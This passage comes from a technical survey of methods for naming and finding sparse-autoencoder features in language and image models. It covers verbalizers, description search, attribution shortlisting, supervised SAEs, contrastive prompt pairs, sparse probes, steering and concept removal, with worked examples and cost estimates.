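These calculations also depend on having enough dictionaries to name. Meng and colleagues trained a separate verbalizer for every layer they tested, and a model may have only a few SAEs on any one layer. A single verbalizer for all layers may be possible, since Li and colleagues trained theirs on features from throughout the model. With only 1,024 features from each layer, or 0.8% of the total, their verbalizer reached 71% of its final score.

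However, a verbalizer saves little money. It replaces only the descriptions, which account for less than 2% of the cost of describing and scoring features in Paulo and colleagues' setup, and detection and fuzzing would still require activating texts. It is more useful to someone who wants to know what a handful of features in a new dictionary mean, because it can describe them within seconds without a search through millions of tokens.

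### Describing visual features

The same approach works for image features if a language model can already read the vision network's output. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 8,192 features on the vision encoders of Gemma 3 and InternVL3, which combine the encoder with a language model that answers questions about the image. To describe a feature, they gave the encoder a blank white image, added the feature's decoder direction at every position and asked the language model to describe the highlighted element. This requires no training beyond that of the original model and the SAE.

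They compared this with showing the language model the five images that activated the feature most, and with a hybrid that adds the feature's direction while the model looks at those images. To test a description, they had an image generator draw pictures from it and measured how often such a picture activated the feature more than a random photograph did. Guessing would give a score of 0.5. In the versions below, a heatmap on each top image showed where the feature was active.

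| SAE | Blank image | Top images | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, middle layer | 0.675 | 0.791 | 0.838 |
| Gemma 3, later layer | 0.773 | 0.857 | 0.908 |
| InternVL3, middle layer | 0.655 | 0.775 | 0.833 |

The blank-image descriptions contain information about the features. In a check on 1,000 features, descriptions scored 0.691 with the real directions and about 0.44 with random ones. But a model given a blank image can also confidently describe something that isn't there. With no feature added, the 27B Gemma model described a stylised bird in flight, while the smaller versions correctly reported a white space. The 27B model was still the best at describing actual features.

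Blank images can help when a feature represents something in the background. For one such feature, the top images gave the description "bird perched on a branch", while the blank image gave a dense cluster of branches with berries. Ferrando and colleagues looked at the 300 features for which the two methods differed most in how well their descriptions matched the active area. For Gemma 3, in 125 cases the blank image gave a description of the background while the top images with heatmaps gave one of an animal. The hybrid method reduced this only to 116, so its descriptions still depend mostly on the top images.

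Ferrando and colleagues report that the hybrid is best on every measure, but in Gemma's later layer it scored below the blank image on one of them. For that measure, they used a segmentation model to outline whatever the description mentioned and compared the outline with the area where the feature was active. The overlap was 0.204 for the blank image and at most 0.196 for the hybrid.

By their formulas, describing a feature from a blank image takes about a fifth of the computation needed with five top images, and it avoids the search for those images. The hybrid is more accurate but saves no computation, since it needs both the search and the five images. A use of the blank-image method that takes less computation is checking existing names. The more closely its description agreed with the one from the top images, the better the top-image description generally scored. These methods don't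 carry over directly to an image generator such as SDXL-Turbo, which has no language model trained to describe its internal activations.

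## Must every feature be named before the right ones can be found?

A user can usually find the features for a chosen concept, such as horses, without naming all the others. If descriptions of the features already exist, searching them takes almost no compute. If they don't, a user can rank the features by their effect on a few prompts and then name only the top ones. Someone who is about to train an SAE and already knows which concepts matter can use labelled examples to tie features to those concepts during training.

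### Searching existing names

Neuronpedia lets users search for features whose descriptions match a concept. Matching exact words would miss a feature described as "equestrian events" when the user types "horse", so it helps to compare meanings instead. *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) does this with an embedding model, which turns texts into vectors so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. It compares the user's query with Neuronpedia's descriptions of features in Gemma 2 2B.

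The SAEs cover 26 layers with 16,384 features each, or 425,984 in total. Comparing one query with every description, using vectors of 3,072 numbers, takes about 2.6 billion FLOPs, around half of what Gemma 2 2B uses to process one token. Writing that many descriptions from scratch would cost about $85 at $0.0002 each.

ConceptViz first recommends a layer. It counts how many of the 10, 100 and 1,000 best-matching features come from each layer, ranks the layers on each count and averages the three ranks. The user then browses a map of that layer's features, opens a promising one and tests it on new text and by steering.

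In one ConceptViz example, a user typed "plant" and chose a layer 4 feature described as "references to plants and plant-related topics". ConceptViz ranks sample texts by how strongly they activate a feature and by how well they match its description. A text that ranks high on one and low on the other may reveal a mistake in the description. Here, one text activated the feature strongly but matched the description poorly because it used "plant" to mean a factory. Amplifying the feature made the model write more about plants when it continued a sentence about a garden, but ablating it to remove references to vegetation might also affect text about factories.

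Another user found a superhero feature by name and then looked for other features that respond to "Superman" and "Batman". They found three, in parts of the map labelled technical, medical and scientific. One of them responded to film franchises, including Harry Potter, but not to older heroes such as Hercules. A search by name alone could easily have missed it.

Twelve computer science students tried ConceptViz and rated its components between 4.4 and 4.6 out of 5 on average. The study didn't compare ConceptViz with a simpler search, so the ratings don't show whether it finds better features.

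### What a search can miss

A search fails if no description mentions the concept. This can happen because the dictionary has no feature for the concept, as with many London boroughs in Claude 3 Sonnet, or because the feature's description is too vague. For example, a feature for horses described as "common nouns" would be almost impossible to find.

Too many matches can also be a problem. Experimenters trying to repeat the Golden Gate demonstration with the Eiffel Tower searched Neuronpedia for features of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They found 19 that clearly referred to the tower, spread over seven layers, but they had to read the top-activating texts and discard features that were about Paris, towers in general or fragments of words such as "iff".

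The descriptions didn't show which of the 19 features would be best for steering. The experimenters started with layer 15, in the middle of the model, where they expected features to represent more abstract concepts. The layer had only one suitable feature, but they still had to find the right strength. At strength 8, the model answered "Who are you?" as if it were a large metal structure, but steering had no obvious effect on its response to a request for business ideas. At strength 11, the business ideas clearly mentioned the tower, but the answer to "Who are you?" became repetitive nonsense.

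The best steering strength was about twice the feature's highest recorded activation, compared with ten times in the Golden Gate demonstration. At that strength, the experimenters had a language model judge the answers to 400 prompts. It gave each answer separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for mentioning the tower, following the instruction and fluency. The experimenters combined the three scores with a harmonic mean, which is zero if any score is zero. The average was 0.44 with steering and 1.67 when they told the unsteered model to mention the tower. Since the lowest possible result above zero is 1, at least 56% of the steered answers must have scored zero on at least one criterion.

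Clamping the feature made the tower appear more often, and penalizing repeated words and sampling less randomly made the text more fluent. Steering eight of the features at once was only marginally better than steering one. The eight may have been near-duplicates, or the very noisy scores may have kept the experimenters from finding the best combination of strengths. The experiment covered one concept in one fairly small model, but finding features by name was clearly easier than steering with them.

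Most stored descriptions cover only what activates a feature, so a search for "war" would miss a feature that activates on business competition but promotes war-related tokens. ConceptViz searches only these descriptions, though a user who opens a feature can spot the mismatch in its vocabulary projection. Adding descriptions of the promoted tokens to the search would help. Contrastive search needs no names because it compares activations on examples with and without the concept.

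### Shortlisting before naming

Chen and colleagues rank features before naming any of them. Their method, PIE, finds the features that matter most for a model's answer to a prompt, then describes and tests only those. Andrylie and colleagues also shortlist features first in their work on language-specific SAE features.

PIE needs a prompt, an altered version of it and a measure of the answer. In one task, the prompt might be "Then, Arthur and Ruby had a long argument, and afterwards Ruby said to", which should continue with "Arthur". The measure could be how far the logit for "Arthur" exceeds the logit for "Ruby". Each feature f then gets a score at each token t:

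S(f, t) = Σ_s (Δa · W_s) · g_s

Here Δa is the feature's activation on the original prompt minus its activation on the altered one, and W_s is the vector that the feature writes at place s in the model. The gradient g_s is how quickly the measure rises as the activation at s changes in each direction.

Suppose a feature's activation is 3 on the original prompt and 1 on the altered one, so Δa is 2. The feature writes (1, 0) at one layer, where the gradient is (0.2, 0.5), and (0, 1) at another, where the gradient is (0.3, −0.1). The score is 2 × 0.2 + 2 × (−0.1) = 0.2, so the feature's extra activation raises the measure by an estimated 0.2. PIE keeps the 100 features with the largest scores in absolute value. One forward and one backward pass give the gradients for every feature, while testing the features one at a time would take more than 4,000 forward passes per prompt.

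The score is a sum because PIE uses cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to several layers. An SAE feature writes at only one place, so the same ranking works with one term in the sum, but it may reduce the naming work by less. In the SAEs used by Paulo and colleagues, fewer than 60 features are active on each token. At that rate, a 20-token prompt would have fewer than 1,200 activations in one SAE, and naming at most 100 of them would cut the work by a factor of 12 at best.

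### How much does shortlisting save?

An average prompt has 4,188 activations in Llama 3.2 1B and 5,190 in Gemma 2 2B. PIE keeps at most 100 of them, a reduction by a factor of about 42 in Llama and 52 in Gemma. The number of features to name could fall by more or less than this, because a feature that is active on five tokens counts as five activations but needs only one name.

Names can also be reused across prompts. Over 2,000 prompts, PIE kept up to 200,000 activations, but they came from only about 4,400 different features in Llama and 4,000 in Gemma. Describing and testing each of these features once costs $103 for Llama and $94 for Gemma, or about five cents per prompt. Chen and colleagues compare these costs with $12,321 and $10,011 for the full dictionaries, which is 119 and 106 times as much.

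Those last two ratios overstate PIE's advantage. The prompts for the name task all come from templates with different names and objects filled in, so the same features recur, and more varied prompts would require more names. Someone without PIE could also reuse names and skip every feature that is never active on the prompts.

The full-dictionary price also includes testing every description. At the price reported by Paulo and colleagues, untested descriptions of all 524,288 Llama features would cost about $105, almost the same as describing and testing PIE's 4,400. Shortlisting also requires ranking the features, which takes about 24 hours on one GPU for 2,000 prompts and would add $48 at $2 an hour. It is therefore worthwhile mainly for users who want carefully tested names or have only a few prompts.

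The shortlist also leaves out much of what the model uses. On the name task, keeping only the top 100 activations preserved an average of 35% of Llama's preference for the right name and 40% of Gemma's. Keeping 800 preserved 76% for Llama and 90% for Gemma, but naming them could cost $18.80 per prompt and would cut the saving for Llama from 42-fold to about fivefold.

Attribution is still a much better guide than activation strength. Chen and colleagues needed about 400 of the strongest activations in Llama, and 800 in Gemma, to keep the model's output as close to the original as the top 100 by attribution did. They also tried reconsidering features just below the cut-off if they worked well in combination with those already selected. One such feature detects words starting with J and supports a later feature for given names. With 50 activations, this version did as well as the basic ranking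 with 75, but with 100 it made almost no difference.

PIE finds the features a model uses to complete a prompt, including some unrelated to the concept a user has in mind. One feature on the shortlist for the Arthur and Ruby prompt responds to "and" between two names. To find features for horses, a user would need prompts whose answers depend on horses, and would then have to read the feature names to separate the horse features from the grammatical ones. PIE's advantage over a name search is that it estimates how much each listed feature affects the output. But the estimate applies to those prompts and to activations near their normal range, so it may not predict the effect of amplifying a feature far beyond that range.

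### Building the names in during training

Searching and shortlisting both depend on which features an SAE learned, and it may have split a concept across several features or mixed it with others. Guiding the training with labels can help prevent this. Labels can also be used after training, as in CASL, which combines an ordinary SAE with supervised alignment to chosen concepts.

Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026) argue in *ClasSAE* that people who want to remove a concept usually know which one in advance. Their SAE needs one class label per image, and they trained it on CLIP's vectors for ImageNet, a collection of images in 1,000 classes. Training also produces a table of how strongly each feature belongs to each class. Only the average is fixed, at 40 classes per feature, so a specialised feature can have a single class and a general one many.

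For every training picture, the method calculates the share of active features that belong to the picture's class. If 380 features are active and 285 of them belong to "Siamese cat", the score for that class is 0.75. Training raises the score of the correct class relative to the others while keeping the reconstruction close to the original vector. This changes both the table and the features.

Stępień and colleagues compared the table with assignments estimated from separate validation pictures, and the two agreed well. Their recommended version scored 0.85 on F1, which combines precision and recall. The best ordinary SAE reached 0.68 with assignments worked out after training, and a control trained on shuffled labels scored 0.01. However, the recommended version left 9.0% of the variance unexplained, compared with 2.7% for an ordinary SAE that selects active features in the same way.

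They also removed the features for one class and checked whether this harmed a classifier for that class more than classifiers for other classes. A higher score means the edit was more selective.

| Features removed | ClasSAE (recommended version) | Best ordinary SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.064 | 0.450 |
| 200 | 0.479 | 0.465 |
| 600 | 0.517 | 0.432 |

ClasSAE spreads each class over many features, so removing 20 of them has little effect. An ordinary SAE does nearly as well with 20 features as ClasSAE does with 200. The labels therefore help most when a user edits hundreds of features at once. This test used edits to CLIP's vectors, so it doesn't show how well the method would work on generated pictures.

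El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, decided what every feature would mean before training started. They listed concepts such as blond hair, standing and holding a gun, and generated about 1,500 prompts that combine them, so each prompt came with its labels. Each concept has ten entries in the sparse code, which are zero when the concept is absent and take the same learned values whenever it is present. A decoder learns to turn the code into the vector that the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 uses to represent the prompt.

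With this design, a user doesn't need to search for the right features. To change brown hair to blond, the user sets the entries for brown to zero and fills in the learned values for blond. Training took about 12 minutes on one GPU. The researchers inspected more than 50 images, and the hair colour changed correctly in all of them. The edits worked even in settings where the training prompts had never combined blond hair with blue eyes.

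The researchers warn that hair colour may be an easy case and that edits sometimes change other parts of the picture. They also didn't compare the method with replacing "brown" with "blond" in the prompt. Because they didn't train an encoder, they could edit only codes built from the training prompts.

*Concept-SAE* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) names only some of its features in advance. For every training picture, a vision-language model decides whether each listed concept is present, and a segmentation model outlines it. No person has to label the pictures, but both models must process all of them. One part of the SAE learns to predict each concept's presence and outline from a vision network's activations, and to rebuild the activations from those predictions. Another part, with 36 unnamed features, learns to represent whatever is left.

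They tested whether the listed concepts stayed in the right place by training the first part only on facial concepts and comparing how well it rebuilt faces and backgrounds. In three early layers of ResNet-18, an image classifier, the error was 1.4 to 1.5 times as large for backgrounds as for faces. The errors were about equal for a comparison method trained on each concept's presence but not its outline. The outlines probably explain much of the difference, though the two methods also differ in other ways.

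Training with labels ties features only to concepts that someone has listed. ClasSAE can identify features for Siamese cats, but it can't label a feature for sadness or for sitting down unless these are among its classes. El Harzli and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't discover new concepts, so adding one requires generating more prompts and training again. The free features in Concept-SAE can represent concepts that aren't on the list, but Ding and colleagues had to search through them by hand to find meaningful ones.

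## How can a concept's features be found from a few examples?

A user who wants to find the features for horses can run a language model on a few sentences about horses and see which features become active. This takes very little computation and no large text collection. But many other features are active on the same sentences, such as features for questions, for animals in general or for the start of a sentence. Most methods therefore compare text that contains the concept with text that doesn't, using between a handful and several thousand examples.

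### Reading one prompt

The simplest search runs one prompt through the model, picks a token and ranks the features by their activation a_i on that token. This was the main way Templeton and colleagues looked for particular features in Claude 3 Sonnet. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the five most active features in their largest dictionary stood for:

1. the Golden Gate Bridge
2. the word "bridge" in several languages
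3. words in phrases involving "Golden Gate"
4. the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, also in several languages
5. names of landmarks such as Machu Picchu and Times Square

The search takes little more computation than running the prompt. For a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on Gemma 2 2B, encoding one token takes about 75 million FLOPs, roughly 1.5% of what the model uses on that token.

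The user still has to work out which of the five features is the right one. Templeton and colleagues found the search much more effective with automatically written descriptions, which let the user quickly see what each feature represents. If nobody has described the features yet, vocabulary projection can help name these five without searching for texts that activate them.

A single prompt can also help trace a particular mistake. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026), which presents SAEs for seven of the team's language models, describes a Qwen3 model that answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. The researchers ranked the features by activation on that answer and found a very active feature for Chinese. Suppressing it removed the Chinese text.

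But the most active features often concern punctuation, syntax or particular words, and a concept that the prompt only implies can rank much lower. Templeton and colleagues had the model complete "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", which requires connecting Bryant to California. The feature for his team, the Los Angeles Lakers, was the 70th most active, and the one for California was 97th.

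Of the ten features whose ablation affected the answer most, only three were among the ten most active. Ranking by attribution, the kind of gradient-based estimate that PIE uses, found eight of the ten. Templeton and colleagues call this example somewhat cherry-picked. Attribution compares the right answer, Sacramento, with an alternative such as Albany, and with some alternatives it found features only broadly related to trivia or geography. On some other prompts, it mainly found features for the output or for simple details of the input.

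### Comparing two sets of prompts

Templeton and colleagues often used several prompts and kept only the features that were active on all of them. They also added negative prompts, which don't contain the concept, and dropped any feature that was active on those. Sometimes a Claude model wrote the prompts, such as when they wanted varied examples of AIs pretending to be good.

Even one negative example can help a lot. Some features were strongly active on many images, whatever they showed, so the researchers dropped every feature that was active on a picture of Taylor Swift. They then ranked the rest by their activity on a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. The bridge feature came first, followed by two for San Francisco and one for landmarks and nature trails.

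Requiring a feature to be active on every positive prompt is risky, because a good feature may miss one of them. A more forgiving method compares average activations. If P is the set of positive prompts and N the set of negative ones, each feature gets the score

s_i = (1/|P|) Σ_{x in P} a_i(x) − (1/|N|) Σ_{x in N} a_i(x)

Since a prompt has many tokens, a_i(x) can be the activation on the last token, or the average or highest activation across all tokens. The features with the largest scores become the candidates. The Qwen Team describe this as the usual contrastive method for finding features to steer with, but they don't say how many examples it needs.

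Suppose a user wants the horse feature and writes four positive prompts: "How fast can a horse run?", "Why do horses sleep standing up?", "What should I feed a pony?" and "When did people first tame horses?" The four negative prompts are "The bridge opened in 1937", "The tenant signed the contract", "Fry the onions for five minutes" and "My neighbour has a dog". Five features have these made-up activations:

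| Feature | Horse prompts | Average | Other prompts | Average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a sentence | 12, 11, 12, 13 | 12 | 12, 12, 11, 13 | 12 | 0 |
| Questions | 8, 7, 8, 9 | 8 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Horses | 6, 7, 4, 5 | 5.5 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 5.5 |
| Animals | 3, 4, 3, 2 | 3 | 0, 0, 0, 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Cooking | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 8, 0 | 2 | −2 |

On the first horse prompt alone, the horse feature would rank third, behind the features for the start of a sentence and for questions. Comparing the horse prompts with the other prompts eliminates the sentence-start feature, which is equally active in both sets. But the question feature now ranks first, because all the horse prompts are questions and none of the others are.

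### Matched pairs

Adding more prompts of the same kind won't solve this problem, because the question feature would separate a thousand horse questions from a thousand unrelated statements just as well. The user can fix it by changing only the concept within each pair. The new negative prompts could be "How fast can a dog run?", "Why do flamingos sleep standing up?", "What should I feed a hamster?" and "When did people first tame cats?"

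| Feature | Average on horse prompts | Average on matched prompts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a sentence | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Questions | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Horses | 5.5 | 0 | 5.5 |
| Animals | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Cooking | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The choice of replacement also affects which features remain. The matched prompts all mention other animals, so the animal feature drops out along with the question feature. If the prompts had been questions about cars and trains, the animal feature would have kept a score of about 3.

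*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes the same difficulty in a search for a politician feature. If the negative examples are names of other people, the search can return a feature for political content in general. If they are random words, it can return a feature for any person, because few random words refer to people. A good negative set would therefore include both names of other people and political text that doesn't name a politician.

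Matched pairs control only for the differences that the user thinks of, so it helps to list other things the feature might represent and write a prompt to test each one. Templeton and colleagues did this with a feature that was active on a misspelled variable, "rihgt", in a short Python program. The feature wasn't specific to Python errors, because it also responded to similar bugs in C and Scheme. Typos in ordinary English didn't activate it, which ruled out a general typo feature. It did respond to division by zero and to invalid inputs, so they concluded that it represents a broad range of errors in code. A few varied prompts like these can be more informative than many more examples of the same misspelling.

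### How many examples are enough?

With very few examples, some features will separate the two sets by luck. Suppose each of N features is active on a share p of all prompts, independently of the concept and of the other features. The expected number that are active on all m positive prompts and on none of the n negative ones is

N · p^m · (1 − p)^n

If 16,384 features are each active on half of all prompts, then testing them on five prompts with the concept and five without it would give 16,384 / 2¹⁰ = 16 features that match perfectly by chance but have nothing to do with the concept. With ten prompts of each kind, the expected number of chance matches falls to 16,384 / 2²⁰, or about 0.02.

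This example is a worst case, because chance matches between two sets of equal size are most common when p is one half. Most SAE features are active much less often. The earlier upper estimate of 1,200 active features for a 20-token prompt would be about 7% of this dictionary.

| Prompts on each side | Chance matches if p = 50% | Chance matches if p = 7% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,096 | 1,067 |
| 3 | 256 | 4.5 |
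| 4 | 64 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 16 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.02 | practically 0 |

Real features differ from this model in other ways. They vary in how often they are active, and the few that are active on a large share of text behave more like the middle column. Related features also often activate together. A prompt about horses, for example, may activate features for animals, farms and racing. Chance matches are therefore likely to cluster, with many in one search and none in another.

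A larger dictionary produces more chance matches. With 262,144 features, all the numbers in the table would be 16 times as high. Allowing mistakes also produces more chance matches. If a feature may be wrong on at most one of ten prompts, 11 patterns are acceptable instead of one, and the number of chance matches rises from 16 to 176.

The calculation suggests that ten well-matched pairs are usually enough to rule out luck for a feature that responds reliably to the concept. The user can find candidates with five pairs and then test them on five new ones, which gives the same protection against luck and can also test other explanations. But no number of pairs will eliminate a feature that tracks something else all the positive prompts share.

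### Fitting a sparse probe

Scoring features one at a time can miss a concept that the model represents with several features together. A probe can combine them. The version that Gurnee and colleagues use, called a k-sparse probe, estimates the probability that a text contains the concept from at most k activations:

probability = logistic(b + Σ_{i in S} w_i a_i), where S has at most k members

The logistic function turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training sets the weights w_i and the constant b so that the probabilities fit the labels. Choosing S is the difficult part, because a dictionary of 16,384 features has about 10¹⁹ possible sets of five.

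Gurnee and colleagues narrow the choice in steps, a procedure they call adaptive thresholding:

1. Compute the difference in average activation for every unit, and keep those with the largest differences.
2. Train a probe on the units that remain.
3. Keep only the units with the largest weights, ignoring the sign, and train a new probe on them.
4. Repeat step 3 with fewer and fewer units.

They reduced the probe from 256 units to one and measured its performance at each size on texts not used for training. Retraining the probe as units are removed matters because a unit's weight depends on which other units are in the probe. They also used a method that provably finds the best set of units, but it is practical only for small sets. They recommend using the difference in averages alone for very fast searches.

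The probing experiments tested single neurons in seven Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The same procedure works on SAE features, but the results for neurons may not hold for them, because neurons are more likely to respond to several unrelated things. Probes can also select features in image generators, where outlines of objects can supply the labels.

A probe's performance at different values of k gives some idea of how the model represents a concept. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of living female soccer players, which a model could represent by combining separate units for being alive, being female and playing soccer. A probe with one unit would then do badly and a probe with three would do well. But the same pattern could come from a concept that groups narrower ones, such as athletes, with one unit per sport. The two cases require different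 edits. To remove all athletes, a user would have to switch off the units for every sport, while switching off the soccer unit to remove living female players would also affect male players.

A probe may also leave out features that the user needs. If two features are near-duplicates, the second adds almost nothing to the prediction, so a small probe tends to keep only one. That one is enough to detect the concept, but ablating it leaves the other in place. Gurnee and colleagues suggest repeating the search after removing the units already found.

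Some concepts can't be detected from a small set of units. A probe needed about 1,024 neurons to tell true statements from false ones with 90% accuracy. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the probe was detecting the model's confusion at an unexpected ending rather than falsehood itself.

### The data a probe needs

Probes need far more labelled text than the contrastive search in the horse example. With only ten prompts on each side and thousands of features to combine, a probe with no limit on k can nearly always fit any labels perfectly. Limiting k reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

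Gurnee and colleagues used these amounts of data for some of the concepts they studied:

| Concept | Labelled data |
|---|---|
| A two-word phrase such as "social security" | 2,000 texts with the phrase, 8,000 with only one of its words |
| The language of a text | 28,084 texts in nine languages |
| A person's occupation | 6,000 names in context |
| A word's part of speech | 281,044 tokens from 1,438 texts |

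The computation is still modest. The 10,000 texts for one phrase have 24 tokens each, or 240,000 in total, about a fortieth of what Paulo and colleagues processed to find activating examples. Many labels also require no new human work, because a program can search for a phrase and a public database can supply occupations. But for a concept such as sarcasm, someone would have to label the texts or trust a language model to do it.

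The researchers used each name at most three times in a dataset, so that the probe couldn't do well by recognising a few famous people. They also used only the activations on surnames, because first names often give away a person's gender.

Even a large dataset can make a neuron look more specific than it is. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that separated the titles of scientific papers from other text with an F1 above 0.95. But titles made up less than half of the text that activated it, and the rest were section headings. The negative examples were mostly random tokens, which included too few headings to lower the score much.

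The two-word phrases had a similar problem. Many neurons separated a phrase almost perfectly from text that contained only one of its words, but also responded to many different unrelated phrases in a wider collection. SAE features should be less prone to this, but users should still check them on ordinary text. A good probe score also doesn't show that the model uses a feature. When Gurnee and colleagues ablated neurons that tracked people's gender or occupation, the model's answers about them barely changed.

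### Finding toxic text with a few features

The Qwen Team tested a simpler use of labels on toxic and clean texts in 13 languages. They worked with Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, whose SAEs have about 32,000 and 64,000 features per layer. For each language, they used 2,000 toxic and 2,000 clean texts to find the features and another 500 of each to test them.

They counted a feature as active on a text if it was active on at least one token, and scored it by the difference in rates:

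Δ_i = share of toxic texts on which i is active − share of clean texts on which i is active

A feature that is active on 80% of the toxic texts and 5% of the clean ones scores 0.75. The strength of the activation doesn't matter, so a feature can't score highly merely because its activations are large. In the first horse example, the horse and question features would both score 1, because each is active on all the horse prompts and none of the others. Text length could also affect the score, since a longer text has more tokens on which a feature might become active.

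The researchers selected between one and ten features in each layer and classified a text as toxic if any of them was active. In each model's best layer, this method reached an F1 above 0.90 on English, compared with 0.67 for calling every text toxic. Adding more features after the first few made little difference, so very few features contained most of the useful signal.

These figures are slightly optimistic because the researchers used the test texts to pick the best layer. However, picking the layer containing the feature with the largest Δ, which requires only the first set of texts, usually gave the same layer or one that performed nearly as well.

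The method kept about 99% of its average performance when it used only a tenth of the data, about 200 texts of each kind, to find the features. Ten examples would give a poor estimate of how often a feature is active, because toxic text is varied and a feature may respond to only some of it. The standard error of Δ can be as high as 0.22 with ten texts of each kind, but is at most 0.05 with 200.

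The Qwen Team trained no additional classifier, but their method still relies on labels. It can reduce the labelling needed in other languages, because features found with English texts also worked well on Russian and French, though they were much less reliable on Arabic, Chinese and especially Amharic. Checking how well the English features work in another language still requires labelled texts in that language.

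### Comparing two versions of a prompt

Cho and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Toward Efficient Sparse Autoencoder-Guided Steering for Improved In-Context Learning*, look for features that make a model better at classifying text. Each prompt contains a few solved examples and a new text to label, such as a news story or a restaurant review. Repeating the new text in the prompt is known to improve performance, so they compare the features that are active with and without the repetition. They call this method Feature Detection through Prompt Variation.

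The comparison uses only the last token of each prompt, where the model is about to give its answer. The method first discards features that are active on fewer than 30% of the examples. For each remaining feature, it calculates two shares:

f⁺_i = share of examples on which i is more active with the better prompt

f⁻_i = share of examples on which i is less active with the better prompt

If a feature is more active with the repetition on 380 out of 400 examples, f⁺ is 0.95. f⁺ and f⁻ may not add up to 1, since a feature can be inactive with both prompts. The method takes up to five features with the highest f⁺ and up to five with the highest f⁻. It adds the decoder directions of the first group and subtracts those of the second to make a steering vector.

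Each example provides its own matched pair of prompts, with the same text and the same task. The two prompts therefore don't differ in topic, but the text appears twice in only one of them. Several features had an f⁺ or f⁻ close to 1, and some of them may only detect this repetition, so a large difference doesn't show that a feature helps with the task.

The table gives the average score on four tasks, where each score is the mean of accuracy and F1. For the last column, the researchers added the steering vector only at the labels of the solved examples, such as "positive" or "sports".

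| Model | Ordinary prompt | Text repeated | Steering at every token | Steering at the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 76.5 | 77.4 | 78.0 | 80.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 69.5 | 70.8 | 72.0 | 73.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.0 | 74.9 | 75.5 | 77.2 |

Steering at the labels gained about 3.5 points over the ordinary prompt. But steering at every token with the same features was only 0.6 to 1.3 points better than repeating the text, so where to steer accounts for much of the improvement. Cho and Hockenmaier didn't test features chosen at random or by another method, which makes it hard to tell how much their method of choosing features contributed.

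The method depends on labelled examples, although Cho and Hockenmaier call it fully unsupervised. Computing the two shares requires no labels, but the user has to know which prompt is better, and that knowledge comes from labelled examples in this study or an earlier one. Cho and Hockenmaier also used 100 labelled examples per class to choose the steering strength from ten values, five of them negative. A negative strength reverses the vector, so the labels could determine whether steering strengthens or weakens the selected features.

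### Using task outcomes as labels

A method called CorrSteer uses the model's own successes and failures instead of positive and negative prompts. It looks for features whose activations correlate with whether the model completed the task correctly. The method requires grading every answer. For multiple-choice questions, an answer key makes this automatic, but for harmful requests, a person or another model has to judge each response.

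Finding features by correlation also requires a fair number of graded answers. Even if none of 16,384 features were related to success, the strongest correlation among them would be around 0.4 with 100 answers and 0.06 with 4,000, assuming independent features and roughly normal activations. Confounds are possible here too. A feature that is active on easy questions would correlate with correct answers, but amplifying it wouldn't make hard questions easier.

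Labelled examples can also produce a steering vector directly, by subtracting the model's average activation on the negative examples from its average on the positive ones. Such a vector contains everything that differs between the two sets, including accidents of the examples. SAE-denoised concept vectors, a method presented at the EACL conference in 2026, use an SAE to emphasise the features that best separate the sets before calculating the vector. In the simplest version, which keeps only a set S of selected features, the vector is

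v = Σ_{i in S} s_i d_i

where s_i is the difference in average activation and d_i is the decoder direction. In the matched horse example, v would be 5.5 times the direction of the horse feature. With the unmatched prompts, selecting the top two features would give 8 times the question direction plus 5.5 times the horse direction. The SAE can filter out small random differences, but not a confound that separates the sets as well as the concept does.

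Denoising raised the rate of successful steering by 4 to 16% across six concepts. Like an ordinary concept vector, the method needs labelled examples with and without the concept.

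## How can features be chosen for image editing without trial images?

A user can choose features for image editing by training probes on stored activations, instead of generating pictures to see what each choice does. Baker's method, ESSI, needs 25 pictures per concept, which a segmentation model labels automatically. By Baker's count, it takes thousands of times less computation than methods that rely on the image generator. But when ESSI also sets the strength of the edit without trial images, the object remains in about a third of the pictures it should be removed from.

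### Why trial images are expensive

Image generators such as SDXL-Turbo start from random noise and, guided by the prompt, remove it with a network called a U-Net. SDXL-Turbo needs one to four passes through the U-Net, while older models often need about 50. In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) trained the SAEs that Baker uses, one for each of four U-Net blocks in SDXL-Turbo. Each block represents the picture as a 16 × 16 grid of patches, so one picture provides 256 activations per block.

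The direct way to test an edit meant to remove horses is to generate images with it and check whether horses still appear. A user who doesn't know how many features to edit, or how strongly, has to repeat this for every combination of number and strength.

Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, use this kind of search to remove objects and artistic styles from Stable Diffusion 1.5. Their method, on which ESSI builds, first ranks the features by

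score_i = μ_i(C) / Σ_j μ_j(C) − μ_i(N) / Σ_j μ_j(N)

Here μ_i(C) is the average activation of feature i on pictures of the concept, and μ_i(N) is its average on other pictures. Each average is divided by the total for all features, so the score compares the feature's share of the activation in the two sets. An SAE with three features might give these made-up values:

| Feature | Average on horse pictures | Share | Average on other pictures | Share | Score |
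|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horses | 6 | 50% | 0 | 0% | 0.5 |
| Animals | 3 | 25% | 2 | 25% | 0 |
| Smooth surfaces | 3 | 25% | 6 | 75% | −0.5 |

The animal feature is more active on the horse pictures, so the difference in averages would give it a score of 1. But the horse pictures also have more activation overall (12 compared with 8), so the feature's share of the activation is the same in both sets.

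To remove the concept, SAeUron changes the activation of each selected feature to

ã_i = γ · m_i · a_i

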